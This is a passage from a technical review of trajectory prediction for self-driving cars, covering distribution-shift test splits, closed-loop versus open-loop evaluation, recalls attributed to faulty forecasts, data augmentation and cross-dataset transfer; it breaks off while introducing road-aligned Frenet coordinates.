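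## How test sets reveal or hide distribution shift

A predictor can fail even with accurate measurements if the scene is unlike those in its training data. Whether a test reveals such failures depends mainly on how researchers divide the recordings into training and test sets.

### What a random split tests

Researchers usually shuffle the recorded scenes, train on most of them and test on the rest. Both sets then contain the same mix of roads, traffic and manoeuvres, so the test measures how well a predictor handles new examples of familiar situations. Hagenus and colleagues point out that the mix in real use rarely matches the one in the training data.

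Rare situations barely affect the average error on a random test set. If a predictor's final error is 1 metre in ordinary scenes and 20 metres in one scene out of a thousand, its average error is 1.02 metres. Rarer situations may not appear in the test set at all. A random test set of 6,750 scenes has about an even chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 10,000 scenes.

Near-duplicates can make a random split even easier. According to *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), Waymo cuts overlapping nine-second examples from 20-second recordings. If researchers shuffle the examples instead of the recordings, nearly identical scenes can end up in both the training and test sets.

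Reporting errors separately for dangerous scenes or particular places shows where a predictor is weak, but if the scenes were split randomly between the training and test sets, the predictor has still trained on similar ones. To test a predictor in unfamiliar situations, researchers have to keep those situations out of the training data. They give every scene a score, put the scenes with the highest scores in the test set and train only on the rest. The scoring rule determines which kind of unfamiliar situation the test covers.

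### Holding out dangerous scenes

*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes by how dangerous they were. It computed quantities such as speed, acceleration and deviation from the speed limit for each road user, and quantities such as the time left before a collision and the time between their arrivals at the point where their paths cross for each pair. It then took the most dangerous value of each quantity and added these values with fixed weights. A scene's score combines the scores of its road users, with more weight for those near the ones the predictor must forecast.

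A score based only on recorded motion would miss dangers that someone avoided. If a driver brakes early for a cyclist, the recording shows two people who never came close. Stoler and colleagues therefore computed a second score for an imagined scene in which one road user continues along its lane at constant velocity while the others move as recorded. They then gave each road user the higher of its two scores.

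The held-out test set contained the 20% of scenes with the highest scores. The comparison splits were a random one and one from an older method that groups scenes by features such as lane shape. The table shows final errors in metres and collisions per 100 predicted paths for the predictor MTR.

| Split | minFDE, familiar scenes | minFDE, held-out scenes | Collisions, familiar scenes | Collisions, held-out scenes |
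|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.58 | 1.59 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Scene groups | 1.50 | 1.55 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Danger score | 1.59 | 1.59 | 4.4 | 10.0 |

With the danger score, collisions more than doubled while minFDE stayed the same, so a test that measured only distance would have missed the change. But the recorded paths also had more collisions in the held-out scenes, 1.7 per 100 against 0.5. Most of these are presumably close passes or labelling errors, since real crashes are much rarer. In tighter traffic, a forecast error of a given size is more likely to produce a predicted collision.

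### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

Held-out scenes can produce larger errors because the predictor has not trained on anything similar, or because they are hard for every predictor. Let $F$ be the familiar scenes and $U$ the held-out ones. Let $e_F$ be the error of a predictor trained only on familiar scenes, and $e_R$ the error of one trained on a random sample of all scenes. Then

$$e_F(U)-e_F(F)=\big[e_F(U)-e_R(U)\big]+\big[e_R(U)-e_F(F)\big].$$

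The first bracket is the performance lost to unfamiliarity, and the second mostly reflects difficulty. To measure them separately, researchers would have to test the predictor trained on the random split on the held-out scenes, excluding any it had trained on. The published held-out results discussed here do not include this comparison.

In SafeShift, familiar scenes make up 80% of the data, so the MTR trained only on them has $0.8\times4.4+0.2\times10.0\approx5.5$ collisions per 100 paths across all scenes. The MTR trained on randomly chosen scenes has 6.1, with the same final error of 1.59 metres. Leaving out dangerous scenes therefore did MTR no visible harm overall, and the doubling in collisions probably comes mainly from harder scenes. The calculation is approximate because the published figures give vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists equal weight, and the number of each may differ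 between the two sets. A-VRNN, an older predictor in the same study, did lose accuracy, with a final error across all scenes about 14% higher than with random training.

### Holding out combinations

*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) describes each road user in the Waymo data in two ways. The ego context covers the road user's own motion, its lane, and nearby signs and crossings. The social context covers the positions, speeds and possible conflicts of others around it. A network compresses each description to 16 numbers, and a clustering method then sorts the results into 11 ego types and 11 social types. These descriptions use only the history, whereas SafeShift's score also uses the recorded future.

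The method then measures each type's difficulty by the error of a Kalman filter's forecast at 2, 4 and 6 seconds, and holds out the hardest types. In the open-world test, these types are absent from training. In the closed-world test, every type appears in training, but some combinations do not. For example, the training data might contain fast cars and busy crossings but no fast car at a busy crossing.

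MTR's minFDE rose by 7.8% in the closed-world test, from 4.63 to 4.99 metres, and by 19.0% in the open-world test, from 4.33 to 5.15 metres. These errors are much larger than SafeShift's, partly because Stoler and colleagues gave every level of difficulty equal weight, so the many easy cases count for less. In both tests, the held-out examples were about 20% harder for the Kalman filter than the familiar ones, so difficulty does not easily explain why the error grew more than twice as much in the open-world test. This comparison is stronger evidence than SafeShift's rise in collisions that unfamiliarity makes predictions worse.

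The true drop in performance may be larger, because LongComp assigns road users to the training and test sets individually. One car in a scene can be a training example while its neighbour is a test example, so the predictor may have trained on the same junction at the same moment.

### Deleting road users who should not matter

*Causal Agents* edits the test scenes. Roelofs and colleagues had five people look at each recording in Waymo's validation data and mark every road user that influenced the self-driving car. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if any of the five marked it, and on average only 13% were relevant. They then deleted the others from the input and had each model forecast the self-driving car's path again.

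The deleted road users should not have affected the driving, so the recorded future is still the right answer. Each scene is compared with its original version, so differences in difficulty between scenes can't explain the results.

| Test | What the rule measures | Source of the measurement | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeShift | Danger of a scene | Recorded and imagined motion | Most dangerous scenes are absent from training |
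| LongComp | Difficulty of a type of situation | Error of a Kalman filter | Hardest types or combinations are absent from training |
| Causal Agents | Influence of each neighbour on the self-driving car | Human judgement | Irrelevant neighbours are absent from the input |

The next table gives minADE in metres, averaged over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds, for the three models trained only to forecast the self-driving car's trajectory.

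| Model | Original scene | Irrelevant road users deleted | Average size of change per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 |

The 25–38% relative change in minADE reported in the paper's abstract counts decreases in error as well as increases. It is the average absolute change per scene divided by the original minADE. Average error rose by only 2% to 8% across the six versions tested. For MultiPath++, increases contributed 0.080 metres per scene and decreases 0.061, for a total change of 0.141 but a net rise of 0.019. Its forecasts improved in 43% of scenes.

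The deletions therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on average, but the average hides some large failures. The prediction error changed by less than 0.1 metres in most scenes, but by more than 1 metre in a few and by as much as 8 metres in some. In one scene, the self-driving car turned right, but the model no longer included a right turn among its forecasts once the irrelevant road users were deleted.

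The models partly distinguish relevant road users from irrelevant ones. Averaged over all models, deleting the relevant road users changed minADE by 0.145 metres per scene, while deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051. Deleting every irrelevant road user changed it by 0.131. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that one cause is that such a deletion can empty a busy street, which produces a scene unlike most of the training data. They also suspect that models use other vehicles to infer where the road is, even with a map.

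Training with some stationary road users removed at random supports the first explanation. This reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres for a version of MultiPath++ that forecasts all road users. It also improved minADE on the original scenes from 0.900 to 0.819, so the model may have become better in general.

### ControlledShifts

These tests use different models, scenes and scores, so their results are hard to compare. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, applied several scoring rules to the same collection of about 45,000 Waymo scenes. Each time, 70% of the scenes served for training, 15% for validation and 15% for the test. The validation scenes resemble the training scenes and form the "seen" split, while the test scenes form the "unseen" split. The benchmark has three shifts:

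- **BackgroundAgents** counts the road users labelled irrelevant in *Causal Agents*. It holds out the scenes with the most of them and deletes them from those scenes before the test.
- **EgoSafeShift** computes SafeShift's danger score from the viewpoint of the self-driving car and holds out the highest scores.
- **Environments** turns each road map into a network of points and links, summarises its shape in numbers, sorts the maps into ten clusters and holds out the clusters that stand apart most clearly.

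Navarro and colleagues trained five models to forecast the self-driving car's trajectory. AutoBot, Scene Transformer, Wayformer and a reduced version of MTR use the map and other road users. A small model called Naive uses only the car's own history. The next table shows the mean of the five models' percentage changes in average error from the seen to the unseen split.

| Split | minFDE | minADE | Miss rate | Collision rate |
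|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (random) | +0.6% | +0.4% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | +23.8% | +26.3% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +13.6% | +2.0% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | +12.7% | +8.5% | −5.4% |

Performance barely dropped on the random split, while every deliberate shift increased the displacement errors. The average collision rate rose only under EgoSafeShift, which increased minFDE the least of the three shifts, so displacement error alone is a poor measure of danger, as in SafeShift.

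The three tests cover largely different scenes. Environments and each of the other two tests have 9% of their combined scenes in common, close to the 8% expected for two random selections of 15%. BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift share only 1%, so the scenes with the most irrelevant road users are rarely the most dangerous ones for the self-driving car.

### The quality and stability scores

Navarro and colleagues summarise each predictor in two scores. Quality compares it with Naive on the same benchmark, and stability compares it with its own results under the random split. For an error measure $m$ such as minFDE,

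$$\text{quality}=\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{Naive}}_{\text{seen}}}{m_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{Naive}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m_{\text{unseen}}}},\qquad
\text{stability}=\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{uniform}}_{\text{seen}}}{m_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{uniform}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m_{\text{unseen}}}}.$$

A value above 1 means the predictor has lower error than its reference. The final scores are averages over five error measures and then over the three shifts. The next table gives the underlying minFDE values in metres, first on the seen split and then on the unseen one.

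| Model | Uniform | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.56 / 10.69 | 11.36 / 12.76 | 10.96 / 11.29 | 8.04 / 7.68 |
| AutoBot | 2.52 / 2.50 | 2.63 / 3.34 | 2.76 / 3.35 | 2.53 / 3.46 |
| Scene Transformer | 4.28 / 4.33 | 4.43 / 5.45 | 3.83 / 4.14 | 3.88 / 4.56 |
| Wayformer | 2.31 / 2.33 | 2.43 / 2.94 | 2.11 / 2.36 | 2.72 / 2.93 |
| MTR | 3.32 / 3.32 | 3.24 / 3.93 | 3.19 / 3.52 | 3.24 / 3.49 |

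For Wayformer on Environments, the unrounded values give

$$\text{quality}=\sqrt{\frac{8.042}{2.717}\cdot\frac{7.676}{2.934}}\approx2.78,\qquad
\text{stability}=\sqrt{\frac{2.306}{2.717}\cdot\frac{2.327}{2.934}}\approx0.82.$$

Wayformer has the highest overall quality score, about 2.8, but ranks fourth of five in stability. Naive ranks first in stability and last in quality. Navarro and colleagues conclude that the two scores measure complementary aspects of robustness.

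### What the scores leave unclear

Stability depends on the error in familiar scenes as well as on how much the error rises under shift. Wayformer's error rose by only 8% from the seen to the unseen roads. Even with no rise, its stability for minFDE would have been 0.85, because the model was already worse on the seen roads than under the random split. On EgoSafeShift, Wayformer's error rose by 11%, yet its stability for minFDE is 1.04 because it did unusually well on the seen scenes.

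The Environments results are hard to explain by the shift alone. All splits use the same scenes, so a model's error on a random test set should lie between its errors on the two kinds of road. But Wayformer's errors of 2.72 and 2.93 are both above its random-split error of about 2.3, and Naive's errors of 8.04 and 7.68 are both far below its random-split error of 10.6. These numbers come from two different Wayformers and two different Naive models, which evidently differ in more than the roads they were trained on.

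Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per benchmark and attributed all differences to the shift. One training run can't support that conclusion, because a second run on the same data can produce a different model, as Jost and colleagues found with QEANet. Repeated runs would show how much of each difference is due to chance.

Naive's result on the Environments benchmark affects both the stability and quality rankings. Without that benchmark, Naive falls from first to fourth in average stability. Quality is measured relative to Naive's errors, so its improvement on Environments lowers the other models' quality scores. If Naive's errors from the random split were the reference, Wayformer's quality for minFDE on Environments would be 3.76 instead of 2.78.

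The average over the five error measures gives little weight to safety, because three of them are displacement errors and collision rate counts for only a fifth. Wayformer predicts collisions more often than Naive on both splits of all three benchmarks, even though its quality score is nearly three times as high.

### What each shift measures

In BackgroundAgents, the held-out scenes come from busier places, and the input no longer contains most of the road users in them. The Naive model never receives other road users as input, so deleting them can't affect its forecasts. Its minFDE still rose by 12%, which must be due to the harder scenes. The other models' errors rose by 21% to 27%, so harder scenes may account for about half of that increase. The lower collision rate is also partly an artefact, because fewer road users remain for a predicted path to hit.

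The held-out roads in Environments are mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings, while the training roads include complex junctions. The benchmark therefore does not measure the more worrying case, in which a predictor trained on simple roads is used on complex ones. It still gives some evidence that unfamiliar maps affect accuracy. On the held-out roads, minFDE rose by 8% to 37% for the four models that use the map and fell by 5% for Naive, which has no map.

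### When a vehicle acts on the forecast

All of these tests are open-loop, meaning they compare forecasts with a recording, so the predictor's output cannot change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a planner uses the forecasts to drive a simulated or real vehicle, and the scene changes as a result.

A predictor with a lower average error is not always better to drive with. Suppose ten cars are in view and only one will cross the self-driving car's path. Predictor A is off by 1 metre for every car. Predictor B is off by 0.5 metres for nine of them and by 4 metres for the one that crosses. B has the lower average error, 0.85 metres, but A is safer. The direction of an error matters too. If the predicted arrival of the crossing car is too early, the self-driving car may brake unnecessarily, but if it is too late, the self-driving car may pull out in front of the other car.

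Acting on forecasts also changes the traffic. If a false forecast makes the self-driving car brake, the driver behind brakes too, and the next forecast starts from a situation that isn't in the recording. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this difference between recorded and actual traffic the dynamics gap.

They measured its effect in the driving simulator SUMMIT. They trained all the predictors on data from the simulator, to avoid a mismatch between recorded and simulated traffic, and drove 50 scenarios with each of eight predictors. The simpler planner, RVO, avoids collisions using a single predicted path for each road user. The more advanced one, DESPOT, accounts for uncertainty and interactions. A driving score combined safety, speed and smoothness.

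Prediction error on the recorded data had no significant relation to the driving score with either planner, RVO or DESPOT. With DESPOT, predictors with larger errors tended to drive better. When Tran and colleagues instead computed the error during the simulated drives, lower error was associated with better driving. They attribute 77% of the original mismatch with RVO, and 70% with DESPOT, to the dynamics gap.

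Those percentages come from changes in a correlation coefficient and are not shares of a whole. With RVO, scoring the best of several forecasts instead of one changed the correlation almost as much as the dynamics gap did. If the total mismatch is the distance from a perfect correlation of −1, the correlation moved from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. With eight predictors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the RVO result is significant and the DESPOT result is not.

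Computing time also affected driving scores. The next table compares scores with DESPOT when the simulator ran in real time and when it ran 30 times slower, which gave the predictors more time.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Score, real time | Score, slowed 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
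| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

With HiVT, a network that uses the map and other road users, the planner drove much worse in real time than with the constant-velocity baseline, and about equally well when it had more time to compute. An open-loop test does not account for how fast a predictor runs. The simulation is also limited because the predictors received perfect positions and the planners controlled only the car's speed along a fixed route. It replaces real drivers with a model of their behaviour, so part of the dynamics gap remains.

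### Newer closed-loop evidence

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, later compared ADE with driving performance in 9,059 real scenarios and again found only a weak relation. They propose a score that combines error with the diversity of the forecasts and gives diversity more weight in critical scenes such as busy junctions. They report that it tracks driving performance better than error alone.

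The method's diversity measure can reward implausible forecasts. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the predicted positions at one time step, the diversity is $\sqrt{\det\Sigma}$, which is proportional to the area the positions cover. Doubling every position's distance from their mean quadruples the score, even if the new paths lead through buildings. The separate error term limits this only partly, because the method gives it less weight in the scenes where diversity counts most.

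Open-loop tests can be more informative if they measure something other than distance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for systems that plan the self-driving car's own path. NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, scores these paths for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Across the eight systems with complete results on both benchmarks, the NAVSIM ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the ranking on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Multiplying only the scores for collisions, staying on the road and progress predicted the Bench2Drive ranking equally well.

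The comparison covers only eight systems, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. Those systems are planners, so the result doesn't show that similar measures would rank separate predictors correctly. It does suggest that the choice of score is part of the problem, along with the use of recordings.

Some newer tests combine the two approaches. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) lets a predictor drive the self-driving car and issue new forecasts as it goes, while all other road users repeat their recorded motion. Errors can then build up, but the other road users don't react to the car. If it drives more slowly than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind may hit it, though a real driver would have braked. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collisions and distance from the recorded path separately at every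 half-second up to six seconds, which shows when the car begins to drift. Distance is still an imperfect measure, because a car that safely waits two seconds longer than the recorded one ends up far from the recorded position. The problem also occurs outside traffic, as Singh's audit of a robot simulator found that predictions improved without any improvement in walking.

### Recalls that blame a forecast

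Driving on public roads is the final closed-loop test, and some failures are on record. Companies in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and in several recalls of driverless cars, the company blamed a wrong forecast.

Cruise recalled the software on 80 cars in 2022 after one of its cars stopped partway through a left turn in San Francisco and an oncoming car drove straight on from a right-turn lane and hit it. Cruise reported that its software could mispredict another vehicle's path or react too little when the path suddenly changed. In 2023 it recalled 300 cars after one of them ran into the back of an articulated bus. The bus's rear section had blocked the car's view of the front section, but the software had kept predicting the bus's movement from the front section.

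Waymo recalled its software in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the tow truck and pickup were facing different directions. In 2025 Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after a crash in Las Vegas. Its robotaxi had predicted that a car approaching from the side would pull into the lane ahead, but the car stopped.

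These cases resemble failures in the tests. A reversing vehicle moves opposite to its heading, and a single position and heading can't describe a bus that bends. But the filings don't show whether the training data lacked such situations, so they can't confirm that distribution shift was the cause. They are also the company's own account of software that outsiders can't inspect. Cruise's 2022 report lists a wrong forecast and a slow reaction as alternative explanations, and a better planner might have avoided a crash with the same forecast.

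Recalls do not show how often forecasts fail. The number of recalled vehicles includes every vehicle that ran the software, whether or not it made the mistake. Most wrong forecasts cause no crash and therefore no filing, and two companies might describe the same failure differently, one as a forecasting error and the other as an error in detection or planning. Calculating a failure rate would require a count of all wrong forecasts, including the harmless ones, and the distance driven under similar conditions.

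## Training data, scene representations and warnings for unfamiliar scenes

Before deployment, developers can limit failures in unfamiliar scenes by changing the training data or the way the network represents a scene. Once deployed, the system can also test whether each scene resembles its training data and switch to a simpler forecast if it doesn't.

### What each augmentation teaches

Hagenus and colleagues list input noise, geometric changes, shortened histories, removed road users and altered maps as ways to create extra training examples. Each method trains the predictor on the assumption that a certain change to the input leaves the future the same or changes it in a known way, so it helps only if that assumption also holds on the road.

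Rotation augmentation turns the history, map and future by the same random angle. The predictor learns that a left turn has the same shape in every compass direction, and the rotation removes any bias from a training set in which most streets run north to south. It helps predictors that use one coordinate system for the whole scene, but not those that already rotate each scene to the target's heading.

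Mirroring swaps left and right, so every recorded left turn also supplies a right turn. A mirrored American scene shows cars driving on the left. The geometry stays consistent because the oncoming lanes also switch sides, but the traffic rules may not match those of countries that drive on the left. Drivers in most of the United States may turn right at a red light, which becomes a left turn in the mirrored copy and is illegal in Britain. Training on mirrored data therefore only roughly prepares a predictor for left-hand traffic.

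Shortened histories omit the oldest positions, or random ones in between, to teach the predictor to forecast road users that the car has only just detected. The recorded future stays correct, as it does under sensor noise. The benefit of a longer history depends on the predictor. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained four predictors on Argoverse 2 with either 1.5 or 4.5 seconds of history. The shorter history raised Wayformer's minFDE by 7% to 9%. AutoBot did about a quarter worse with the longer history at two of the three sampling rates, though its results varied widely between training runs. With 4.5 seconds of history, giving Wayformer a position every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.5 seconds raised its minFDE from 1.34 to 1.49 metres. Schumann and colleagues suspect that dense input encourages overfitting to tiny differences.

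Removing the map from training examples trains a predictor to rely on observed motion when the map is missing or out of date. The recorded future trajectory stays correct because the real road was still there. But if a lane is bent, the future trajectory has to bend with it, or the example shows a car leaving the road for no reason.

According to Hagenus and colleagues, training on altered data tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered data, and mixing the two limits the loss.

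### When a deletion makes the recorded future wrong

Suppose one car follows another at 10 m/s. The car in front brakes, and the follower brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after about 17 metres. If an augmentation deletes the front car but keeps the follower's recorded future, the new example shows a driver stopping on an empty road.

Suppose 900 training examples show a car that keeps driving on a clear road, and 100 show a car about to brake behind another. Deleting the front car from 50 of the braking examples leaves 950 examples that appear to show a clear road, including 50 in which the car stops. The predictor learns that a car on a clear road has about a 5% chance of stopping suddenly. If it is trained to make a single forecast that minimises squared error, its predicted eight-second endpoint falls 3.3 metres short for every car that keeps driving.

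A developer can avoid this by deleting only non-causal road users, meaning those whose removal would not have changed what the target did. That requires labels like the human judgements in *Causal Agents*. Deleting only stationary road users is easier but not always safe, because a parked car can make the target swerve.

The same altered example is correct if the deletion represents a detector that missed the front car. The car was there and the target did stop, so a predictor given that input should assign some probability to stopping. The share of such examples should then match the rate at which the detector misses cars, which is far below one half.

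### Simulated trajectories

A simulator can generate events that recordings almost never contain, such as thousands of cases of wrong-way driving at different speeds and on different roads. It also gives the exact state of every road user, including hidden ones, so a developer can add any sensor error and still know the correct answer.

Adding rare events to the training data raises the probability that the predictor assigns to them. Suppose a waiting car pulls out dangerously in 10 of 10,000 recorded cases, and a developer adds 1,000 simulated ones. The event now makes up 1,010 of 11,000 examples, so the predictor learns a probability of 9% instead of 0.1%. A self-driving car that acted on this would constantly brake for waiting cars. Giving each of the 1,010 examples a weight of 1/101 in the training loss restores the correct probability while keeping the variety that the simulated cases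 add.

Simulated behaviour is harder to correct. If every simulated driver turns across traffic when the gap exceeds 5 seconds, a model trained on them will predict with certainty that a driver with a 4.9-second gap will wait, although real drivers accept different gaps. Domain randomisation draws each simulated driver's accepted gap, reaction time and braking strength from a wide range, so that the model learns to spread its forecasts over several outcomes or to infer a driver's habits from their past motion. Ranges that are too wide make the forecasts needlessly vague, and no range covers behaviour that the simulator can't represent, such as one driver waving another through.

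A simulator's states are also free of sensor errors, so a predictor trained on them does not learn to handle those errors. Simulating the errors can work well, as it did in tests by Da Silva Martins and colleagues, but those tests used recorded paths of real pedestrians and so did not evaluate simulated behaviour. RobustTraj's extra scenes also started from recorded traffic.

Fine-tuning continues the training on real recordings, usually with smaller steps. It can correct predictions of common behaviour, such as the gaps that most drivers accept, but real recordings contain few rare events, so the network may forget what it learned about them. Keeping some simulated examples in the training data reduces that risk. The fine-tuning experiments described below start from networks trained on real recordings of other places. A network trained on simulated traffic is probably a worse starting point,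 because simulated drivers are artificial as well as unfamiliar.

### Making Argoverse 2 and Waymo comparable

A predictor trained on one dataset can fail on another simply because their file formats differ. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) therefore converted the Argoverse 2 and Waymo data to a common format before testing transfer between them.

| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | Common form |
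|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 s | 1.1 s | 5 s |
| Horizon | 6 s | 8 s | 4.1 s |
| Road users to forecast per scene | 1 | up to 8 | 1 |
| Lane boundaries | yes | not at junctions | no |
| Training examples after conversion | 199,908 | 472,235 | |

The common map contains only lanes and crossings. Waymo's longer history comes from moving the present time step 3.9 seconds later in each recording, which affects how hard the forecasts are.

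The study compared EP, a network whose inputs and outputs are polynomials, with Forecast-MAE and QCNet, which both use lists of positions. EP has 345,000 parameters, compared with QCNet's 7.6 million.

Each scene has one designated road user to forecast, but training can use the others as extra targets. Forecast-MAE makes one forecast for each of the others and gives it less weight. QCNet makes several forecasts for every road user and weights all road users equally. Yao and colleagues built a version of EP for each approach, and the equal-weight version, EP-Q, transferred better.

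### What a polynomial rules out

A polynomial predictor outputs the coefficients of a curve for each coordinate,

$$x(t)=a_0+a_1t+a_2t^2+\dots+a_nt^n,$$

instead of a separate position for every step. A forecast of 41 positions contains 82 numbers, while two polynomials of degree 5, for example, have 12 coefficients in total. The curve can't zigzag from step to step, so the network can't reproduce jitter that happened to be in its training data.

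Fitting a curve to the input history smooths it. If 50 positions have independent errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a fitted polynomial of degree 5 has a typical error of $0.35\,\sigma$ over the window. The error is still $0.72\,\sigma$ at the present step, the end of the window, because there are no later positions to constrain the curve. A low-degree polynomial also has limited flexibility. If a car brakes hard and then stands still, its position over time has a sharp corner, which the polynomial rounds off.

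*RetroMotion* (2025) tests a similar restriction by building each coordinate's 80 future positions from 16 smooth cosine waves. This helped even without a distribution shift. With training and test data both from Waymo, it reduced minFDE from 2.15 to 2.10 metres and raised average precision from 0.176 to 0.194.

### Why transfer looked good in only one direction

Yao and colleagues expected the larger Waymo dataset to produce predictors that generalise better. The next table gives EP-Q's average error in metres for a single forecast, including errors on unfamiliar data calculated from the differences the team published.

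| Training data | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Waymo | 1.46 | 0.82 |

They compared each predictor's error on unfamiliar data with its own error on familiar data. EP-Q's error was 2% lower on the unfamiliar set when it was trained on Argoverse 2, but 78% higher when it was trained on Waymo. They offer two possible reasons without confirming either. Lengthening Waymo's history may have moved many of the difficult manoeuvres out of the period to be predicted, so that predictors trained on Waymo learn to make easier forecasts. Waymo's tracks are also less noisy, so a predictor trained on them may be unprepared for the noise in Argoverse 2.

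Much of the asymmetry disappears when both predictors are compared on the same test set. The Waymo-trained predictor had 26% more error on Argoverse 2 than the predictor trained there, while the predictor trained on Argoverse 2 had 39% more error on Waymo than the Waymo-trained one. By this measure, transfer from Waymo was slightly better, which reverses the original comparison. That comparison mixed the effect of unfamiliar data with the difficulty of the test set, and Waymo's converted scenes appear to be easier. However, the Waymo-trained predictor had more than twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the 39%.

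The advantage of polynomials also depends on how the result is expressed. These are minFDE values over six forecasts, in metres, for predictors trained on Waymo. EP-F is the version of EP that uses Forecast-MAE's approach to extra targets.

| Predictor | Tested on Waymo | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.21 | 74% |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.83 | 1.37 | 65% |
| EP-F | 0.83 | 1.33 | 62% |
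| EP-Q | 0.80 | 1.20 | 49% |

EP-Q has by far the smallest percentage increase in error, but its actual error on Argoverse 2 is only about 2 centimetres below QCNet's. The researchers also had to limit QCNet to 50 road users and 80 map elements per scene because they lacked memory. It is still impressive that EP-Q matched QCNet on unfamiliar data with about a twentieth as many weights.

### From American streets to German roundabouts

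Schumann and colleagues tested a larger change of scene by running predictors trained on Argoverse 2 on the German roundabouts of rounD, in cases where a driver at the entrance must either yield or go first. They then fine-tuned the same predictors on rounD, using a twentieth of the epochs they used to train predictors on rounD alone. The table shows minFDE over six forecasts, in metres.

| Predictor | Argoverse 2 only | Argoverse 2, then fine-tuned | rounD only |
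|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 6.34 | 3.59 | 3.62 |
| FJMP | 15.07 | 6.99 | 5.78 |
| AutoBot | 12.46 | 3.18 | 3.99 |
| Wayformer | 8.07 | 2.68 | 2.98 |

Without fine-tuning, the final errors were 1.8 to 3.1 times those of predictors trained on roundabouts. Fine-tuning closed the gap for three predictors and most of it for FJMP. The paper describes the fine-tuning both as a short run and as training on a small subset of rounD, so it's unclear whether the method needs fewer recordings or only less computing time. The comparison also doesn't count the original training on Argoverse 2.

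Even without fine-tuning, at least 96% of the time the predictors assigned a higher probability of going to a driver who went than to one who yielded. But the probabilities were inaccurate, differing from the actual frequencies by at least 0.42 on average. Fine-tuning mostly didn't reduce this gap, and for ADAPT the gap grew from 0.42 to 0.50. Fine-tuning repaired the predicted paths, but a planner that relied on the probabilities would still be misled.

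The paper also reports that predictors trained on the more varied Argoverse 2 suffered less from adversarial perturbations, but this evidence is doubtful. When Wayformer had trained only on rounD, its minADE rose from 1.4 to about 10.2 metres whether the attack could move positions by 0.25 metres or by 1 metre, and whichever predictor the attack targeted. If the perturbations themselves caused the damage, larger ones should have done more harm. Something common to all the attacked data, such as the smoothing applied to the altered paths, may be the main cause.

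### Variety can matter more than size

Demmler, Häringer and colleagues found a similar pattern with QCNet in *Beyond Features* (2025). They recorded their own dataset, L4, in Stuttgart and Sunnyvale, California. It has 90,000 scenes, compared with 250,000 in Argoverse 2, but includes country roads, roundabouts and motorway speeds of up to 150 km/h. The table shows minFDE over six forecasts, in metres.

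| Training data | Tested on L4 | Tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.37 | 0.60 |
| Argoverse 2, then L4 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The model trained on Argoverse 2 had twice the error on L4 of the model trained on L4. The L4 model's error on Argoverse 2 was only 65% higher than that of the Argoverse 2 model, even though L4 is the smaller dataset. Fine-tuning the Argoverse 2 model on L4 made it as accurate there as the model trained on L4 alone, but raised its error on Argoverse 2 from 0.60 to 0.82 metres. Developers who fine-tune a predictor for a new city should therefore retest it in the old one.

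Within L4, a predictor trained only in Stuttgart had a minFDE of 0.71 metres in Sunnyvale, the same as one trained there. The predictor trained only in Sunnyvale transferred poorly, with an error of 1.78 metres in Stuttgart against 0.71. Training on data from both places reduced the Sunnyvale error to 0.58 metres. These results don't isolate the effect of national driving habits, because the Stuttgart data are larger and more balanced between town and country, while more of the Sunnyvale data come from motorways.

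### Road-aligned coordinates

Another approach is to describe motion in a way that changes less from place to place. Frenet coordinates give a vehicle's position by its distance $s$ along the centre of its lane and its sideways offset $d$ from that centre. If $c(s)$ is the point on the centreline at distance $s$ and $n(s)$ is the direction at right angles to it, the position on the ground is

$$p=c(s)+d\,n(s).$$

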